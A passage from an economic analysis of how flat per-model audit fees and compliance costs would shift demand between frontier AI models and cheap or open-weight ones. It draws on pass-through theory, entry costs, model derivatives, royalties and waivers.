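Their model simplifies the market heavily by assuming that the competing AI models are equally capable, that a supplier can choose only a high or a low fee, and that there are no rival hosts or deployers that run the weights themselves. Most of these assumptions matter little for whether F cancels out, since subtracting the same F from two profits never changes which is larger, even if one model is much better. But F cancels only if it is the same for both suppliers and the deployer uses one model at a time. Xu and colleagues say that costs specific to one supplier, costs that depend on how much a developer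 discloses, and fixed costs large enough to stop a deployer from operating would have further effects on competition.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes a cost that this view excludes, because it does not apply to all the alternatives being compared. A developer pays a penalty only if its model falls short of the regulator's definition of open source, which gives it a reason to release something more open.

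### The burden follows volume

The burden of a per-model fee depends on the model's sales volume, regardless of its quality. The table shows a $1 million annual fee spread over three sales volumes.

| Tokens sold in the year | Fee per million tokens | As a share of a $1 price | As a share of a $10 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | $1 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 billion | $100 | 10,000% | 1,000% |

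A flat fee per model comes to the same amount per token for a frontier model and a cheap one that sell the same number of tokens. The fee per token falls only as a model sells more. The same point about licences was already familiar in the nineteenth century. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Sidgwick observed that a licence charge that doesn't vary with the amount of business gives large employers an advantage over small ones.

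Suppose that, contrary to the lump-sum argument, every seller spread the fee across the tokens it sold and raised its price accordingly. If the frontier model and the cheap model each sold 1 trillion tokens, the relative price would fall to 5.5, as it would under a charge of $1 per million tokens. If the cheap model sold 100 trillion tokens instead, its price would rise only to $1.01. The relative price would then rise to 10.9, and the fee would favour the cheap model.

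The rule from the Alchian–Allen case, that the relative price falls when tH/tL is below pH/pL, shows where the dividing line is. With equal fees and sales of VH and VL tokens, the charge per token is F/VH for the frontier model and F/VL for the cheap one, so tH/tL equals VL/VH. The condition becomes

pL·VL < pH·VH.

The two sides are the revenues of the two models, so even with full pass-through, a per-model fee makes the frontier model relatively cheaper only if it earns more revenue than the cheap model. A leading frontier model probably earns more than most open-weight models, but a specialised frontier model with few customers may earn less than a popular open-weight one.

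### Sellers that price at average cost

Many companies say they include fixed costs in their prices. Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu (2015), in *Average-cost pricing*, report a survey of more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries. More than a third said the market set their prices. Among those that set their own, about three-quarters added a margin to total costs and about a quarter added one to variable costs only. The proportion using total costs ranged from 62% in Britain to 84% in Spain, and was about the same for small and large firms. In a 2016 survey, full-cost pricing was still the most common method, but Martin notes that market-based pricing had become a close second.

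A developer that followed the total-cost rule literally would pass the cost of the audit on to its customers. In 1939 Hall and Hitch reported that most of the 38 businessmen they interviewed priced this way, and economists argued about such answers through the 1940s. Fritz Machlup objected that managers may maximise profit without saying so, just as a driver can overtake a lorry without being able to describe the physics involved. According to Altomonte and colleagues, the dispute faded in the early 1950s, when Richard Heflebower persuaded many economists that the size of the mark-up depends on demand. A firm that adds 40% to its total costs, but trims this to 30% when customers start to leave, may end up close to the price it would have chosen by ignoring fixed costs. The firms in the European survey named customers' response to price changes as one of the main influences on their mark-ups.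 We can therefore learn from their answers how they calculate a price, but not whether a new fee would raise it.

*Fixed costs matter even when the costs are sunk* (Kamphorst, Mendys-Kamphorst and Westbrock, 2020) shows that a fixed cost can make raising the price the right decision if the firm is short of cash and selling more today increases its future profit. If either condition is missing, the paper's model gives the textbook result that a fixed cost doesn't affect the price.

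Suppose a small developer sells access to its own model at $1 per million tokens and makes $600,000 a year before any audit fee. It could make at most $1.5 million, by charging $1.50, but it keeps the price low because customers who build products on the model this year will probably keep paying for it in later years. A $500,000 audit still leaves it a profit, so it stays at $1. With a $1 million audit, it would lose $400,000 at that price. It has no savings and cannot borrow, so it has to raise its price enough to cover the fee, perhaps to $1.20. A fee above $1.5 million would bankrupt it at any price. A developer with enough savings would pay the $1 million, accept a year's loss and keep charging $1.

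Kamphorst and colleagues find that a higher fixed cost will usually lead a firm to raise its price somewhat, even if it is not close to bankruptcy, when lenders charge more interest as its debts grow. The higher fixed cost makes it more expensive for the firm to give up profit today. Altomonte and colleagues give a related explanation, in which a firm prices at average cost when it has to keep its risk of bankruptcy below some limit.

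A $1 million fee could therefore lead small developers that are still building a customer base to raise their prices, while well-funded developers keep theirs the same. If the small developers sell cheap models, frontier models become relatively cheaper. But some cheap open-weight models come from large companies such as Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and sells access to them through its own cloud service. A company of that size is unlikely to have to reprice Qwen because of a $1 million audit.

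### Competition among hosts

Hosts are in a different position if the regulator charges each one for every model it serves. Orland (2025) describes the standard case in which identical sellers with constant running costs and no fixed costs compete on price. Each undercuts the others until the price equals the cost of one more unit, and none makes a profit. Hosts competing this way would have no money left to pay a fee.

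Suppose twelve hosts together sell 12 trillion tokens a year from one open-weight model. Running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and each host owes a fee of $1 million a year. A host with a twelfth of the sales needs an extra $1 per million tokens to cover its fee. But once all twelve have paid, a host charging $2 can win customers by cutting its price to $1.90, so the price may fall back towards $1. Some hosts will then stop selling the model rather than pay for another year. If three remain, with 4 trillion tokens each, an extra 25 cents per million covers the fee. How close the price comes to $1.25 depends on how hard the three compete.

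Sidgwick expected competitive and monopolised trades to differ in this way. Competing sellers tend to pass a licence charge on to customers over time, whereas a seller whose extra profits exceed the charge absorbs it. If hosts raised the open-weight model's price to $1.25 while the frontier developer absorbed its own fee and stayed at $10, the frontier model would cost 8 times as much as the open-weight one instead of 10 times. A fixed fee would then have the effect that Alchian and Allen predicted for a per-unit charge.

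Flat fees would add little to the price of the most popular models. At its early-December rate on OpenRouter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 would process about 4,000 trillion tokens a year. Twelve fees of $1 million, spread over those tokens, come to 0.3 cents per million tokens. That would add about 6% to a price of 5 cents, roughly the average for open-weight models on OpenRouter in November. But a little-used model could become much more expensive, or hosts could stop offering it.

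### Evidence from licence fees

The fees governments charge mobile phone operators for radio frequencies give some idea of whether sellers pass on fixed costs. An operator usually pays most of the fee upfront, and the amount doesn't depend on how many calls its customers make.

European countries with expensive licences for second-generation mobile networks also had expensive phone services. A typical package cost about €750 a year in the countries with the highest licence fees and €550 in those with the lowest, according to *Een prijs van veilen* (2002), an article by the economists Theo Offerman and Jan Potters in the Dutch journal *ESB*. They caution that high phone prices may explain the high licence fees, because operators will bid more for a licence where they expect to charge more.

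Castells and Bahia (2019) tried to separate the two directions in *The impact of spectrum prices on consumers*, using data on 229 operators in 64 countries from 2010 to 2017. For developed countries, they could not tell whether high fees had affected consumer prices. In developing countries, an increase in the fee equal to one percentage point of revenue was associated with a 0.5% rise in the price of a mobile data package, but not under all their methods. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, employed both of them and campaigns against high fees, so the lack of a clearer effect is notable. Bauer found no statistically significant lasting effect on prices in an earlier study of mobile licences.

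Castells and Bahia found much stronger evidence that expensive licences slowed investment. If the operators that paid the most had paid typical prices, their 4G networks would have covered 7.5 percentage points more of the population by the end of 2017. A fee that doesn't change prices may therefore still reduce quality later. An AI developer that paid for an audit out of its research budget might take longer to improve its next model, which would give buyers a reason to switch models even if prices stayed the same.

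Offerman and Potters also tested the lump-sum argument in a laboratory, which avoids the problem of telling cause from effect. Four participants sought two places in a market, and the two who got in then competed on price. In some groups the places went to the highest bidders, and in others the experimenters drew lots. The market was identical either way, with an equilibrium price of 60. Average prices were close to 60 during ten practice rounds. After an auction they rose above that level, and they were higher than after a lottery. The published paper, *Does auctioning of entry licenses induce collusion* (2006), reports no such effect with only one seller.

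Their explanation is that participants who had just paid a lot took more risks to recover it. With two sellers, one risky strategy is to set a high price and hope the other does too. A monopolist is already charging close to the most profitable price, so it has nothing to gain from such a gamble. The economists Al-Najjar and Baliga reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to the trade press article *Do high spectrum prices damage investment incentives and increase consumer prices*, they think sellers are most likely to pass on sunk fees in markets that are neither fully competitive nor monopolies.

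A few companies sell frontier models, while many hosts may sell the same open-weight model. If the laboratory effect held in this market, a large fee might raise the prices of frontier models more than those of cheap open-weight ones, and move buyers away from frontier models. But an audit fee differs from the fee in the experiment because a regulator sets it, so firms don't have to outbid rivals. It would also be tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the British competition authority, accepts that firms may sometimes pass on fixed costs and advises investigators to check rather than assume. For a $1 million fee on a model with large sales, the lump-sum argument is a reasonable starting point.

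### When a flat fee stops projects

A per-deployment fee is also the same whichever model the deployer picks, much like F in Xu and colleagues' model. It can still raise the frontier model's share without making anyone switch from one model to the other, because it can lead some deployers to use neither.

Suppose each of many deployers is considering one project. The cheap model has a quality of 1 and the frontier model a quality of 2. Deployers differ in how much they value each unit of quality, and these values, v, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A project costs 0.2 with the cheap model and 0.8 with the frontier model. A deployer therefore gains

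v − 0.2 from the cheap model and 2v − 0.8 from the frontier model.

The cheap model is worth using if v is above 0.2. The frontier model is better if 2v − 0.8 is greater than v − 0.2, which means v is above 0.6. Deployers with v between 0.2 and 0.6 choose the cheap model and those with v between 0.6 and 1 choose the frontier model, so each model has sales of 0.4, or half the market.

A fee of 0.1 per project reduces the gains to v − 0.3 and 2v − 0.9. Because the fee reduces both gains equally, the frontier model is still the better choice when v is above 0.6. But the cheap model is now worth using only if v is above 0.3, so its sales fall to 0.3 while the frontier model's stay at 0.4. This raises the frontier share from 50% to 57%. For any fee f below 0.4, the frontier share is 0.4/(0.8 − f), or 67% for a fee of 0.2 and 80% for a fee of 0.3.

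The relative price has also fallen, from 4 to 3, but nobody has changed models. These deployers weigh the difference in price, which is still 0.6, against the difference in quality.

The result depends on cheap-model users being the most likely to drop their projects when a fee is added. Suppose there are also 0.2 deployers, on the same scale, whose projects only the frontier model can handle and are worth 0.85 to them. They make 0.05 each before the fee, so a fee of 0.1 makes all their projects unprofitable. Frontier sales then fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and cheap-model sales from 0.4 to 0.3, which lowers the frontier share from 60% to 57%. Difficult projects with such thin profits are plausible, since frontier tokens cost so much more.

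A flat fee may change a model's share of tokens less than its share of projects. A fee of $50,000 stops only projects that would have left the deployer less than $50,000 better off, and many of these are probably small. If the cheap model loses a hundred small internal tools but keeps one large customer-service system, its share of projects could fall sharply while its share of tokens hardly changes.

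### When a firm must approve each model

Xu and colleagues consider a deployer that uses one model at a time, but a firm can send easy tasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to a frontier model. If the firm has to test and approve each model at a cost of F a year, using both costs it 2F a year. Approving only the frontier model saves F, but the easy tasks then have to run on a more expensive model.

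Suppose the easy tasks take E million tokens a year on either model. Moving them to the frontier model costs an extra (pH − pL)·E, so the cheap model earns its approval only if

E > F/(pH − pL).

With an approval cost of $50,000 and prices of $10 and $1 per million tokens, the break-even volume is 50,000/9 million tokens, or about 5.6 billion. A firm with less easy work than that each year saves money by dropping the cheap model and sending everything to the frontier one. Unlike the loss of marginal projects, this is a real switch from one model to the other, and it happens even though neither model's price has changed.

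The threshold rises as the price gap narrows. If the frontier model costs 50 cents per million tokens and the cheap one 5 cents, close to OpenRouter's November averages for closed and open-weight models, the firm would need about 111 billion tokens of easy work to justify the second approval. The threshold also rises if the cheap model needs more tokens to do the same job. At prices of $10 and $1, a cheap model that uses three tokens for each frontier token saves only $7 per million frontier tokens, so the threshold becomes 7.1 billion frontier tokens.

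A firm with few tasks that need the frontier model can also drop it. Suppose the cheap model can't do the difficult tasks, and having staff do them costs $40 per million tokens the frontier model would have used. Approving the frontier model then saves $30 per million tokens, which covers the $50,000 only if the firm has more than about 1.7 billion tokens of difficult work a year. The table gives the annual cost of each arrangement for three firms, including approvals.

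| Easy and difficult work, in tokens a year | Both models | Frontier model only | Cheap model only | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion and 3 billion | $133,000 | $110,000 | $173,000 | Frontier only |
| 100 billion and 1 billion | $210,000 | $1,060,000 | $190,000 | Cheap only |
| 100 billion and 3 billion | $230,000 | $1,080,000 | $270,000 | Both |

Without approval costs, all three firms would use both models. Approval costs raise the frontier model's share of tokens from 50% to 100% at the first firm and reduce it from about 1% to zero at the second. The third firm pays for both approvals, and its share stays the same. A firm whose work falls below both thresholds keeps the model that would cost more to drop. For example, with 5 billion tokens of easy work and 1 billion of difficult work, dropping the cheap model would add $45,000 in token costs and dropping the frontier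 model would add $30,000 in staff costs, so the firm would keep the cheap one.

The overall effect therefore depends on how firms' work divides between easy and difficult tasks, and on how many firms use more than one model. It may look quite different measured in customers than in tokens. At a $9 price gap, a firm that drops the cheap model moves at most 5.6 billion tokens a year to the frontier model, because a firm with more easy work than that would keep both models. A thousand such firms would together move less than 5.6 trillion tokens a year, while OpenRouter alone processed 250 trillion in one week in November. At a gap of 45 cents, the limit for the thousand firms is about twenty times higher, at 111 trillion tokens a year, which is still less than half of that week's traffic.

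## The view that flat fees drive cheap and open-weight models out

A $1 million audit can lead a developer to withdraw a model or cancel a planned one, even if the audit changes no prices. People who hold this third view expect many of the lost models to be cheap, open-weight ones.

### Which models can cover a flat fee

Once a developer has trained a model, keeping it on the market for another year is worthwhile only if

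(p − c)·V > F.

Here p is the price of a million tokens, c is the cost of producing them, V is the number of tokens sold in the year, in millions, and F is the annual fee. The left side is the model's revenue minus its running costs. A developer that already charges its most profitable price can't increase this amount by charging more, so if the amount is below F, the developer does better by withdrawing the model.

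The table applies a $1 million fee to four invented models, each sold only by its developer.

| Model | Price and running cost per million tokens | Tokens sold in the year | Revenue above running costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier flagship | $10 and $4 | 50 trillion | $300 million | Stays |
| Popular open-weight flagship | $1 and $0.90 | 100 trillion | $10 million | Stays |
| Specialist model for lawyers | $20 and $5 | 40 billion | $600,000 | Goes |
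| Small general model | $0.20 and $0.15 | 5 trillion | $250,000 | Goes |

The fee removes both the most expensive model and the cheapest. Both have low revenue, about $1 million a year or less.

A low price is still a disadvantage, because a cheap model usually earns less on each token. If two models have the same percentage margin after running costs, the one at a tenth of the price has to sell ten times as many tokens to cover the same fee. The frontier flagship covers the fee with its first 167 billion tokens, whereas the small general model would need 20 trillion.

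After these withdrawals, the frontier flagship's share of tokens stays at about 32% if the small model's customers move to the popular open-weight model and the lawyers move to the frontier one. But a fee above $10 million would remove the popular open-weight model too, leaving only the frontier flagship. The frontier share can therefore stay almost flat over a wide range of fees and then jump when the last good substitute is withdrawn.

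An annual fee also leads developers to withdraw old models sooner. Suppose a model earns $3 million above running costs in its first year, and that this amount halves each year. With no fee, its developer could keep selling it as long as anyone wanted it. With a fee of $1 million a year, the developer would withdraw it after two years, because it would earn only $750,000 in the third. A one-time fee at release wouldn't have this effect, but the developer would have to pay it out of the same earnings that pay for training.

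### Fixed costs and the number of sellers

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) uses a simple case to show how fixed costs limit the number of firms in a market. Identical firms choose how much to produce, and buyers spend a fixed total of S. With N firms in the market, each earns S/N² before set-up costs. Firms enter until this no longer covers the set-up cost K, so the number of firms is roughly the square root of S/K.

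Suppose buyers spend $100 million a year on small specialised models, and developing one costs $100,000 a year. The market then has room for 31 developers. A $1 million fee raises each developer's cost to $1.1 million and leaves room for only 9. A frontier market with $10 billion of spending and development costs of $1 billion has room for 3 developers with or without the fee, because the fee is only a thousandth of the cost of developing a frontier model, compared with ten times the cost of developing a small one.

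Fewer sellers also means higher prices. In this model, the price with N developers is N/(N − 1) times the running cost, so the fall from 31 developers to 9 raises it by about 9%. This happens because the remaining developers face fewer rivals, not because they pass the fee on directly. If competition is fiercer, the market supports even fewer firms. When products are identical and firms undercut each other until price equals running cost, a second firm could never recover its set-up cost, so only one enters.

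Sutton also considered industries in which firms can win customers by spending more on quality. In those industries, a bigger market leads each firm to spend more, rather than leading to more firms. Frontier AI looks like such an industry, which would keep it concentrated even without a flat fee.

Sutton's simple case treats all firms as alike, so it can't predict which ones would leave. Marc Melitz's model of international trade, from *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (2003), can, because its firms differ in productivity while each pays the same fixed cost to operate. After variable costs, a firm keeps 1/σ of its revenue, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between firms' products. If σ is 5, a firm needs $5 million of revenue to cover a $1 million fixed cost. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an article on a Chinese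 business news site, puts the developer MiniMax's gross margin at 17.9% in the first half of the year, which implies that it would need a similar amount, about $5.6 million of sales for each $1 million of fees.

In Melitz's model, a higher fixed cost drives out the least productive firms, and the survivors take over their customers. The least productive firms have the highest running costs and charge the highest prices, so a flat fee removes the expensive sellers and keeps the cheap ones. Melitz adds that higher productivity can also mean better quality at the same cost, in which case the firms with worse products leave. A low price does not drive a firm out under either interpretation.

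### Models that earn nothing for their developer

The developer of an open-weight model does not necessarily earn more when people use the model more, because other companies can host it. If outside hosts sold all 100 trillion tokens of the popular open-weight model in the table, buyers would still spend $100 million on it, but a developer with no royalty would earn nothing from those sales to cover the fee. By the condition above, any fee would be too much.

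Chinese developers are close to this position. According to 虎嗅网, the research firm Rhodium found in September that cloud platforms usually pay no licence fee to the lab whose open weights they host. The main Chinese model businesses had combined annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, even though open-weight models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway. Still, $10.7 billion would cover many audits, so the developers in real difficulty are those that publish weights and sell nothing.

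If the developer of an open-weight model stops paying the fee, it can't recall the weights, and under a permissive licence anyone with a copy can keep running and sharing it. The regulator then has to decide whether hosts may keep selling the model. If they may, developers have little reason to pay. Otherwise, one of the hosts has to pay, or the model disappears from the hosted market while its copies circulate elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise with a closed model, because the developer that owes the fee also controls every copy.

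### Does each derivative owe a fee?

People who download open weights often change them and publish the result, called a derivative. Some derivatives are fine-tunes, which are models trained further on extra material, such as medical notes. Others are quantizations, which store the same parameters less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 151,448 of them in a summer 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes. A fee of $10,000 on each would come to $1.51 billion, about a seventh of the combined annualised revenue of the main Chinese model businesses. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, so fees on new ones alone would come to between $657 million and $767 million a year. Alibaba's own count, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is more than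 300,000, which would bring the total to more than $3 billion.

Alibaba would pay hardly any of this money. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. Other people and companies had published the rest, and many of them would presumably delete a free file rather than pay $10,000 to keep it online.

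The total raised by a flat fee depends almost entirely on what the regulator counts as a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) count about 1,500 mainline open models, on which the rest are built. A $10,000 fee on each of those would raise $15 million. The same fee on all 2.96 million public repositories on Hugging Face would raise $29.6 billion if everyone paid.

A single release shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, now lists 37 quantizations and three fine-tunes. Their publishers owe a total of $400,000 if every derivative counts, or $30,000 if only fine-tunes do. It is reasonable to argue for leaving out quantizations, since they are meant to behave like the original, but the case for leaving out fine-tunes is weaker because training on a few dozen examples can be enough to remove a model's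 safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that European guidelines place a developer's duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant, and that the most dangerous changes take too little computing to qualify. To catch them, a regulator would have to look at very small projects, which are the least able to pay.

### The case as its supporters put it

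The best-known recent defence of open models is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let a business match each job to a suitable model instead of "paying frontier-model prices for every task", that competition between open models lowers prices, and that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

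The letter was a response to a possible ban. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several AI company leaders opposed a ban on Chinese models, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who shared the letter. Two days before the letter was published, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the government might put the Chinese developer Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). The signatories don't mention fees, audits or compliance costs. Their argument applies to a flat fee only if the fee would remove models as a ban does, which has to be shown separately.

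The list of signatories is slight evidence against the view that frontier developers want such costs in order to get rid of cheap rivals. OpenAI and Google signed, though Anthropic didn't. But Google also publishes open models and rents out the computers that run them, so it has interests on both sides. Many of the other signatories, including Nvidia and the hosting companies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, earn money when people use open weights.

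Academic writers make the point about costs more directly, though often in passing. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites a 2023 work by Engler for the claim that compliance costs can "paradoxically reinforce concentration". Its own model covers deployers that have already committed to a supplier. If switching is expensive, the deployer gains less from monitoring the supplier, which then has less reason to prevent harm. In a worked example without independent audits, expected harm is 0.37 when switching is expensive and 0.27 when it is easier. A fee that left deployers with fewer alternatives could therefore undo some of the benefit of the audit it paid for, but probably not all of it, since the paper also finds that strong enough independent audits reduce harm however expensive it is to switch.

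Estimates of what regulation costs small firms tend to come from interested parties and to measure something other than a fee. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a survey for the trade association ACT, which put the losses from delayed AI launches at €94,000 to €322,000 a year for an average European or British start-up, and at €160,000 to €453,000 for small firms directly covered by the rules. Losses of this size could put a small company out of business, but they aren't a flat cost, because a delay costs each firm roughly in proportion to what it would have sold. A three-month delay would cost the frontier flagship in the table about $75 million in revenue above running costs, and the specialist model about $150,000.

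### One audit for many hosts

A regulator could avoid much of this by charging once for each set of weights, however many firms sell access to them. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese financial news report, counts at least ten providers of Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest open-weight model. If ten providers split one $1 million audit instead of each paying for their own, the cost to each would fall from $1 million to $100,000.

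Sharing an audit makes technical sense because the hosts start from identical files, and a regulator can check that they match. But the audit wouldn't cover everything each host does with those files. DigitalOcean, one of K3's hosts, chose its own hardware, adjusted the software that runs the model and then tested the result against Moonshot's benchmark. A shared audit of the weights could be combined with a short test like this for each host, which would cost much less than a second full audit.

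Getting anyone to pay is harder, because once one host has bought the audit, the other nine can sell the audited model without contributing. Each therefore has a reason to wait. The regulator could prevent this by accepting the audit only from hosts that had paid a share. If each host's share were proportional to its sales, the fixed fee would become a per-token charge. If the hosts sold 10 trillion tokens a year between them, they would owe 10 cents per million tokens. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the same model. For a little-used model, even a single shared fee could be many times the price of its tokens.

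### Sponsors with other reasons to pay

Some companies publish open weights to sell something else. The AI Wire reports that Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, each published more than 200 new open models in the first eight months of 2026, more than anyone else. A model that earns nothing can still be worth its fee to a sponsor if it helps to sell chips or cloud services. The condition for keeping it becomes

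(p − c)·V + B > F,

where B is what the model adds to the sponsor's profits elsewhere.

The size of the fee still matters because a sponsor would weigh B model by model. At $10,000 each, 200 models would cost Nvidia $2 million, which it would hardly notice. At $1 million each, they would cost $200 million, and Nvidia would have some reason to publish thirty instead. Alibaba, which says it has released more than 460 open models, would owe $460 million at the higher rate. It would surely keep the largest Qwen models and might drop many minor versions.

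Investors can also cover such costs for a while. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek's valuation was about 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, and that MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research. Developers in this position already spend far more than they earn, hoping to earn it back later. A $1 million audit of a flagship model wouldn't change their plans, though it might discourage them from releasing an experimental model that nobody expects to make money.

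### Charging the hosts

Developers can also start charging hosts. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers might charge cloud platforms to host their models, an idea the bank called "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Kimi K3's licence already required a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has had, together with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over twelve consecutive months. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) describes similar conditions for MiniMax M3 and for Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3.8-Max.

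By late August, Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms and was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their income from K3, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Reuters report. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not agreed on how to verify the number of tokens each cloud company sold. At 30%, hosts would have to sell $3.3 million of K3 a year for Moonshot's share to cover a $1 million fee.

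GLM-5.3's licence is a poor example of paid weights, though it sometimes appears in the same discussion. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The clause doesn't require a payment, but it gives Z.ai a chance to bargain with the largest cloud companies. Every other host can sell access to the model without paying Z.ai. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard permissive MIT licence with no such condition.

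If royalties become common, they may favour frontier models more than the fee does. A host that spends $1 to produce a million tokens and pays 30% of its sales in royalties has to charge $1.43 to break even. A frontier model priced at $10 would then cost 7 times as much as the hosted model, down from 10 times. A royalty that only covered the audit would be much smaller. For a model with $100 million of hosted sales, 1% would be enough, and would raise the price by about a cent. A developer with the power to demand 30% has no obvious reason to stop at 1%, but the additional increase would then come from its wish for profit, not from the regulator's fee.

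Royalties would do little for small models. 虎嗅网 notes that Alibaba kept the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also notes that SiliconFlow, which it calls China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the thresholds. A developer of a little-used model is in an even weaker position, because a host can drop the model.

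### Waivers

A regulator could excuse small developers from the fee, and several existing laws are already more lenient towards open or small models. Whether a waiver would reach the right models depends on how the regulator measures size. A test based on the developer's total revenue would exempt a start-up's specialist model but not a minor Qwen model with equally few users, because Alibaba's revenue is large. A test based on the model's own revenue would exempt both, but it would also exempt a very popular open-weight model whose developer collects nothing from hosts, which may be the kind of model the regulator most wanted to audit.

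Kimi K3's licence illustrates the effect of a test based on company size. As 虎嗅网 points out, a start-up with $19 million of revenue, all from selling access to models, doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot. A cloud company with $10 billion of revenue needs one as soon as it starts offering K3, before it has earned anything from the model.

Any cut-off also gives firms near it a reason to stay small. If developers with less than $5 million of revenue owe nothing and the rest owe $1 million, a developer that grows from $4.9 million to $5.1 million gains $200,000 of revenue but owes $1 million. Charging a percentage of only the revenue above the cut-off would avoid this, but the charge would no longer be flat.

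### Use outside the fee's reach

Users who have a model's weights don't need a company to host it. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where regulators can't easily count tokens or check certificates. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, some use will move to these programs and some to foreign providers.

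His evidence concerns restrictions much harsher than a fee. It includes the smuggling of export-controlled chips and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. People have much less reason to evade a fee that adds a few cents per million tokens. The comparison is better when the fee makes every domestic host drop a model, because for users that is the same as a ban.

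The models most likely to lose their hosts are often the ones people can most easily run themselves, because they are small. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all Hugging Face downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small ones can run on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a company would need a cluster of expensive chips to run it privately.

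Larger models can also be hosted abroad, if the law lets domestic customers buy from foreign hosts. A lone software developer may not care where the model runs, but a bank or hospital usually does, and its auditors would object to an uncertified model wherever it ran. Such customers would probably replace a withdrawn model with one whose fee had been paid, either another open-weight model or a frontier one.

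Users who avoid the fee by running models themselves could make it look more effective than it is. If a thousand small users moved from a hosted open-weight model to their own machines, the frontier share on OpenRouter and Vercel would rise without anyone buying more frontier tokens.

### Which open-weight models are exposed

Most open models would be at risk. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, so a $10,000 fee would be more than $50 per download for each of them. Just 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If the others, about 2.9 million, disappeared, the site would lose less than 1% of its downloads. Some of the lost models would be duplicates or abandoned experiments, but others would be the only model for a rare language or a narrow scientific task, and their few users might have no alternative.

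Flat fees are fairly unlikely to drive out heavily used flagships such as Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models. Their developers can draw on sales, investors or a parent company to pay the fee, and if a developer refused, enough hosts depend on its model to split the cost of an audit. Large, established developers like these make the models behind much of the cheap open-weight use that competes with frontier models, so most of that competition would remain if small models disappeared.

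Popularity is not always enough to keep a model available under a flat fee. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which programs use to compare the meanings of texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. A $1 million fee would come to less than a tenth of a cent per download, but somebody would have to volunteer to pay it. An old free model may have no company behind it with a reason to do so, and thirteen of the site's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022.

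Of the models exposed to a flat fee, those fine-tuned inside companies are the ones whose loss would most directly help frontier developers, because firms often fine-tune a cheap model to do a job that would otherwise need a frontier one. If the frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and the fine-tuned one costs $1, a $10,000 fee on the fine-tuned model wipes out the saving unless the firm uses at least 1.1 billion tokens a year. A $1 million fee raises that threshold to 111 billion. Customised models are already a substantial business for hosts such as Fireworks, and how much of it a fee would threaten depends on how the tokens are divided among customers. A few very large customers would pay the fee and carry on, but thousands of small ones would have to return to an unmodified open-weight model, if one could do the job, or buy from a frontier developer.

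## The view that present rules put their costs on frontier models

Few governments impose the same compliance costs on every AI model. Apart from China's registration rules and proposals to tax tokens, most AI safety laws and bills place their main duties on models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many also exempt developers with revenue below a certain level from those duties. Frontier developers therefore bear most of the cost, and the developers of most cheap models pay little or nothing.

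Suppose such a rule adds $1 per million tokens to the price of a $10 frontier model and nothing to the price of a $1 open-weight model. The frontier model then costs eleven times as much as the open-weight one, up from ten. The Alchian–Allen prediction fails here even under the tH/tL rule, because the cheap model's charge is zero and any charge on the frontier model raises its relative price.

Legislators chose thresholds because they expect the most capable models to be the most dangerous, not to help cheap ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-wrote two of the bills, said one of them "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

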